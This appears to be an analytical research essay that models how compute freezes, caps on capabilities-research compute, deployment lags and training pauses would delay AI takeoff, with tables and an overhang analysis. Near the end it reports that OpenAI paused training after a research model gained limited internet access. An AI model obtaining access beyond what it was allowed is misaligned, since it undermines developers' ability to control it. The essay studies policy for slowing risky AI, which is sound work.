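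Growth in frontier training compute has not slowed so far. In November 2026, Epoch AI still put it at fivefold per year. The argument could still hold, because it is about a company's total stock of chips. Epoch AI expected training compute to keep growing at that pace for another one or two years as companies gave training a larger share of their chips. It also acknowledged that lead times can shrink. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, and each tenfold increase in compute might add as little as four months to the lead time.

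### Freezing compute at a given date

In one run of the AI Futures Model, training and experiment compute stop growing at the start of 2027. With Kokotajlo's parameters, AI that can do all of a developer's coding then arrives in 2039 instead of 2030. Getting from there to superintelligence takes well over five years instead of 1.3.

If compute instead stops growing at the start of 2029, automated coding arrives in March 2031, 2.2 years after the freeze rather than 1.2. The step to superintelligence takes four years. The later freeze delays automated coding much less because that milestone is already close when the freeze begins, and a freeze has little effect at first. The company keeps its chips and makes progress at nearly the old rate, but each year it falls further behind where it would have been if compute had kept growing.

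Software growth slows gradually for the same reason. The model's developers estimate that ten times as much experiment compute raises research effort 2.5-fold, which corresponds to an ε of 0.4. Given how fast experiment compute and staff are growing, about 70% of the growth in research effort comes from compute. Without that contribution, software growth would average about half of what it would have been over the first twelve years, and would eventually fall to 30%.

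With *T* frozen in 2027, the company's cumulative training compute, *C*, still doubles in seven and a half months and reaches 5.8 times its starting level after three years. A simple explanation for the fourfold slowdown leaves out this growth. It assumes that half of past progress came directly from larger training runs, that this half disappears, and that the other half proceeds at half speed, which treats a constant flow of training as no training at all.

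The AI Futures Model multiplies compute by software (*C* × *S*), so every later software gain applies to all of that compute. The table shows the effect in a simplified calculation with a β of 0.3, measured in years from the freeze to automated coding. Compute first grows fivefold a year and software threefold, then the freeze holds chips and research effort constant.

| Start of freeze | Without a freeze | AI Futures Model | Simplified, *C* × *S* | Simplified, flow-weighted |
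|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3 | 12 | 11.3 | 14.0 |
| 2029 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.6 |

The simplified version matches the full model closely partly by luck, because it leaves out both new staff and AI's growing share of research. The comparison between the formulas is more reliable because both columns share those omissions. With the flow-weighted formula, the 2027 freeze would delay automated coding until about 2041, and the 2029 freeze would delay it by an extra five months. The published run therefore probably understates the effect of a freeze.

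The starting forecast is also out of date. According to *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), the AI Futures Project's median date for AI that clearly outperforms top human experts is now July 2027. If that is right, a freeze in January 2027 would come only six months before the milestone, and its effect would be closer to that of the 2029 freeze in the older forecast. In the simplified calculation, the freeze would stretch six months of progress to about eight months under *C* × *S* and nearly nine under the flow-weighted formula. These figures are only a rough guide because progress in the middle of a takeoff wouldn't be this steady.

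### Capping the share that goes to research

A government could also let companies keep adding chips but limit what they do with them. Larsen and Dean propose that companies use at most 15% of their compute for capabilities research and move the rest to customers, safety research and safeguards. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is too short to make AI safe and want governments to use it to agree on a more durable policy.

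The broad definition of capabilities research includes experiments, data generation, training and the internal use of AI for any of these, as well as safety work that also makes AI more capable. In the example of an uncapped company, capabilities research takes 64% of the compute, and another 2% serves customers in ways that later feed into training. Reducing the combined 66% to 15% is a 4.4-fold cut.

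With a β of 0.3 and an ε of 0.65, a 4.4-fold cut in research compute would make progress about three times slower than a freeze would, if compute stayed constant after the cut. But a cap limits only the share of compute that goes to research, and total compute keeps growing. If it grows 2.8-fold a year, the rate that ronbodkin gives for the AI Futures Project's projection, the company regains its original research compute after 17 months. From then on, it reaches each level of research compute 17 months later than it would have without the cap.

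This gives a simple estimate of the delay. A capped company follows the same exponential path as an uncapped one, only later. The long-run delay is therefore the time in which total compute grows 4.4-fold:

delay = ln(4.4) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor of compute)

The delay is 17 months at 2.8-fold growth, 14.5 months at the 3.4-fold growth that AI 2027 projected, and 11 months at fivefold growth. It is the same under all the formulas for effective compute, because in each of them, delaying the compute path delays the capability path by the same amount. It also doesn't depend on β or ε.

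The actual delay would be shorter at first. On the first day of the cap, the company has a better model and better software than when it last used so little compute. The cap also doesn't reduce its number of human researchers. Larsen and Dean's estimate of a year is therefore plausible, as long as AI's contribution to research doesn't accelerate so fast that compute growth no longer determines the rate of progress.

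The cap's effect depends heavily on whether companies comply. Larsen and Dean want them to log every job on their chips, classify each as capabilities work or not, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, after an outside auditor has checked them. They think strict auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that means six percentage points, a company could use 21% of its compute for capabilities research while reporting 15%. At 2.8-fold growth, the long-run delay would then fall from 17 months to 13.

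The cap developed from an August 2026 proposal in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Companies would use at least 70% of their compute for customers and at least 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for capabilities research. The AI Futures Project tested these minimums in its takeoff model, starting when AI can do all coding. It assumed that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, so the company effectively had 10% for capabilities research.

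The AI Futures Project found that a constant-share cap adds most of its extra time at fairly low capability levels. For example, a cap that makes every stage of takeoff three times slower adds two years to a stage that would have taken a year, but only two months to one that would have taken a month. The project would prefer the extra time late in takeoff, when the risks are greater and more capable AI can help with safety research.

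Unlike a cap, a deployment lag slows progress more later than at first. It requires companies to do AI research with models that are at least, say, nine months old. Companies keep all their compute, so *T* and *K* don't change, and the rule only reduces what AI contributes to research. The effect is small while AI contributes little, but much larger when each new model is a far better researcher than the last. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, posted on the forum LessWrong, elifland and romeo (2026) slightly favour caps over lags and would ideally combine them, to get a cap's immediate slowdown and a lag's long-term one.

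Shifting compute to safety research delays AI progress only if the compute comes from capabilities research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that can also use compute that would have served customers, which leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged. If a takeoff at full speed had a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, using customers' compute for extra safety research early on would reduce this to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research lowered the risk by at most one more percentage point. In the model, safety research reduces risk much more than delay does, but this result depends on how effective Gan assumes safety research to be.

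### When spending returns

Suppose a company stops training for a year but keeps buying chips and improving its software. It could rent out the idle chips. When it resumes training, *T* and *S* are where they would have been without the halt. Only its best model is out of date, and the question is whether the company can catch up.

Under the flow-weighted formula, the company lacks the effective compute it would have added during the halt. If compute grows fivefold a year and software threefold, *E* would have risen from 1 to 15 without a one-year halt, so the gap is 14 units. The gap stays the same size after training resumes, while the trend grows fifteenfold a year. *E* is at 7% of its trend when training resumes, 76% six months later and 94% after a year.

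Even a much longer halt would hardly change the later figures. If chips and software stay on trend, the company reaches at least 74% of the trend value within six months of restarting and at least 93% within a year, however long the halt lasts, because most of the trend value by then comes from training done since the restart.

Under the multiplicative formula, the company starts at 20% of the trend because software progress has raised the value of its old training. It then recovers more slowly than under the flow-weighted formula, reaching 64% after six months and 84% after a year, because software progress also raises the value of the missing FLOP. The flow-weighted company has overtaken it after seven weeks. A current-budget formula would put the company back on trend on the first day, as if training took no time.

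Whether the company fully catches up depends on what continued during the halt. The next table uses the flow-weighted formula and assumes that both inputs return to their usual growth rates when training resumes.

| What kept growing during the year | *E* on resumption | After 6 months | After 1 year | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and software | 7% of trend | 76% | 94% | None |
| Chips only | 7% | 26% | 32% | 5 months |
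| Software only | 7% | 17% | 19% | 7 months |
| Neither | 7% | 7% | 7% | 12 months |

The second row probably understates software progress. After a year without research, the company has five times as many experiment chips, and the next improvements are no harder to find than before. With an ε of 0.65, software growth would restart at 2.8 times its old rate, so the company would make up part of the loss.

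The third row shows what happens if investors leave during the halt and return at its end. Because of lead times, the company can't quickly make up for a year of missed purchases unless it rents chips from companies that kept buying.

### Do pauses build up an overhang?

An overhang is progress that a company could make quickly once a restriction ends. Critics of pauses worry that AI would improve faster after a pause than it would have without one, leaving people less time to react at the most dangerous moment. Supporters reply that a pause only moves everything to a later date. The first and last rows of the table correspond to these two positions, so the disagreement is largely about which inputs a pause would stop.

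A halt that affects only training creates a large overhang. When training resumes, the company in the first row doubles *E* in nine days and increases it tenfold in two months, compared with three and ten months on the normal trend. The halt therefore delays nearby capability levels much more than distant ones:

| Effective compute, relative to the day training stopped | Months to reach it on trend | Months with a one-year halt | Delay |
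|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3.1 | 12.3 | 9 months |
| 10× | 10.2 | 14.1 | 4 months |
| 100× | 20.4 | 21.0 | 18 days |
| 1,000× | 30.6 | 30.7 | 2 days |

If AI becomes dangerous at a hundred times today's effective compute, a year without training delays that point by less than three weeks. This supports the argument in the June 2026 essay *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that pauses don't give people the most time at the capability levels where they need it. The essay argues instead for adjustable limits on research compute and a tax on deploying highly capable AI.

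However, the calculation probably exaggerates the overhang. It assumes that software improves just as fast without new models, but AI that does part of the research would stop getting better. Researchers also couldn't test new methods in progressively larger training runs, so a run many times the size of the last one might reveal problems that smaller runs would have exposed earlier. And some algorithms help only at a scale the company hadn't yet reached.

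Other effects could make the overhang larger. Researchers with few chips might look harder for efficient methods, some of which would also work well with many chips. However, there is little evidence that companies neglect such methods now. The AI Futures Project points out that companies might generate training data in advance during a pause, and that people would continue to make inference more efficient.

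In the most extreme version of the worry, a company or country breaks an agreed slowdown. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, if detection took several days, the violator's intelligence explosion might be over before others noticed. Catching up takes months at ordinary rates of software progress. It could take days only if many AI researchers were already available and improved software much faster than people do now.

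An overhang doesn't shorten the delay if the company can't use it all at once. Suppose that after the halt a government lets *E* grow only at its old rate of fifteenfold per year. The full twelve-month delay then remains. The government would initially have to limit the company to a third of its original training flow, because software would be three times as efficient. The company's chips would by then allow five times the original flow, so it could use only a fifteenth of the flow available to it. Its training flow could then grow fivefold per year.

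In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) favours regulating speed in this way over a pause. He thinks halting progress and resuming it later in a worse position would be a blunder. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious about an agreement. If negotiations failed, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing to China. Both proposals would avoid a sudden return to full speed. Lifland's would also leave a smaller overhang than a halt in training alone, because it stops research too.

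### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Eleven days is too short to affect chip deliveries much, and researchers could continue other work, so the pause resembles the case in which chips and software keep growing.

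At the growth rates used above, *E* would have been 8% below its trend when training resumed, 4% after three months and 2% after six. The initial eleven-day delay would have shrunk to less than a week by the end of the year. These are upper estimates, because the pause covered only the most capable models. If all software research had stopped as well, software efficiency would have been about 3% lower on 1 October, and OpenAI could have recovered that loss only by doing research faster than before.

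Even a mild permanent restriction would have a larger effect than the pause. If new safety rules reduced OpenAI's training flow by 10% and did not affect its research, *E* would settle 10% below its trend, a delay of two weeks that would not shrink over time.
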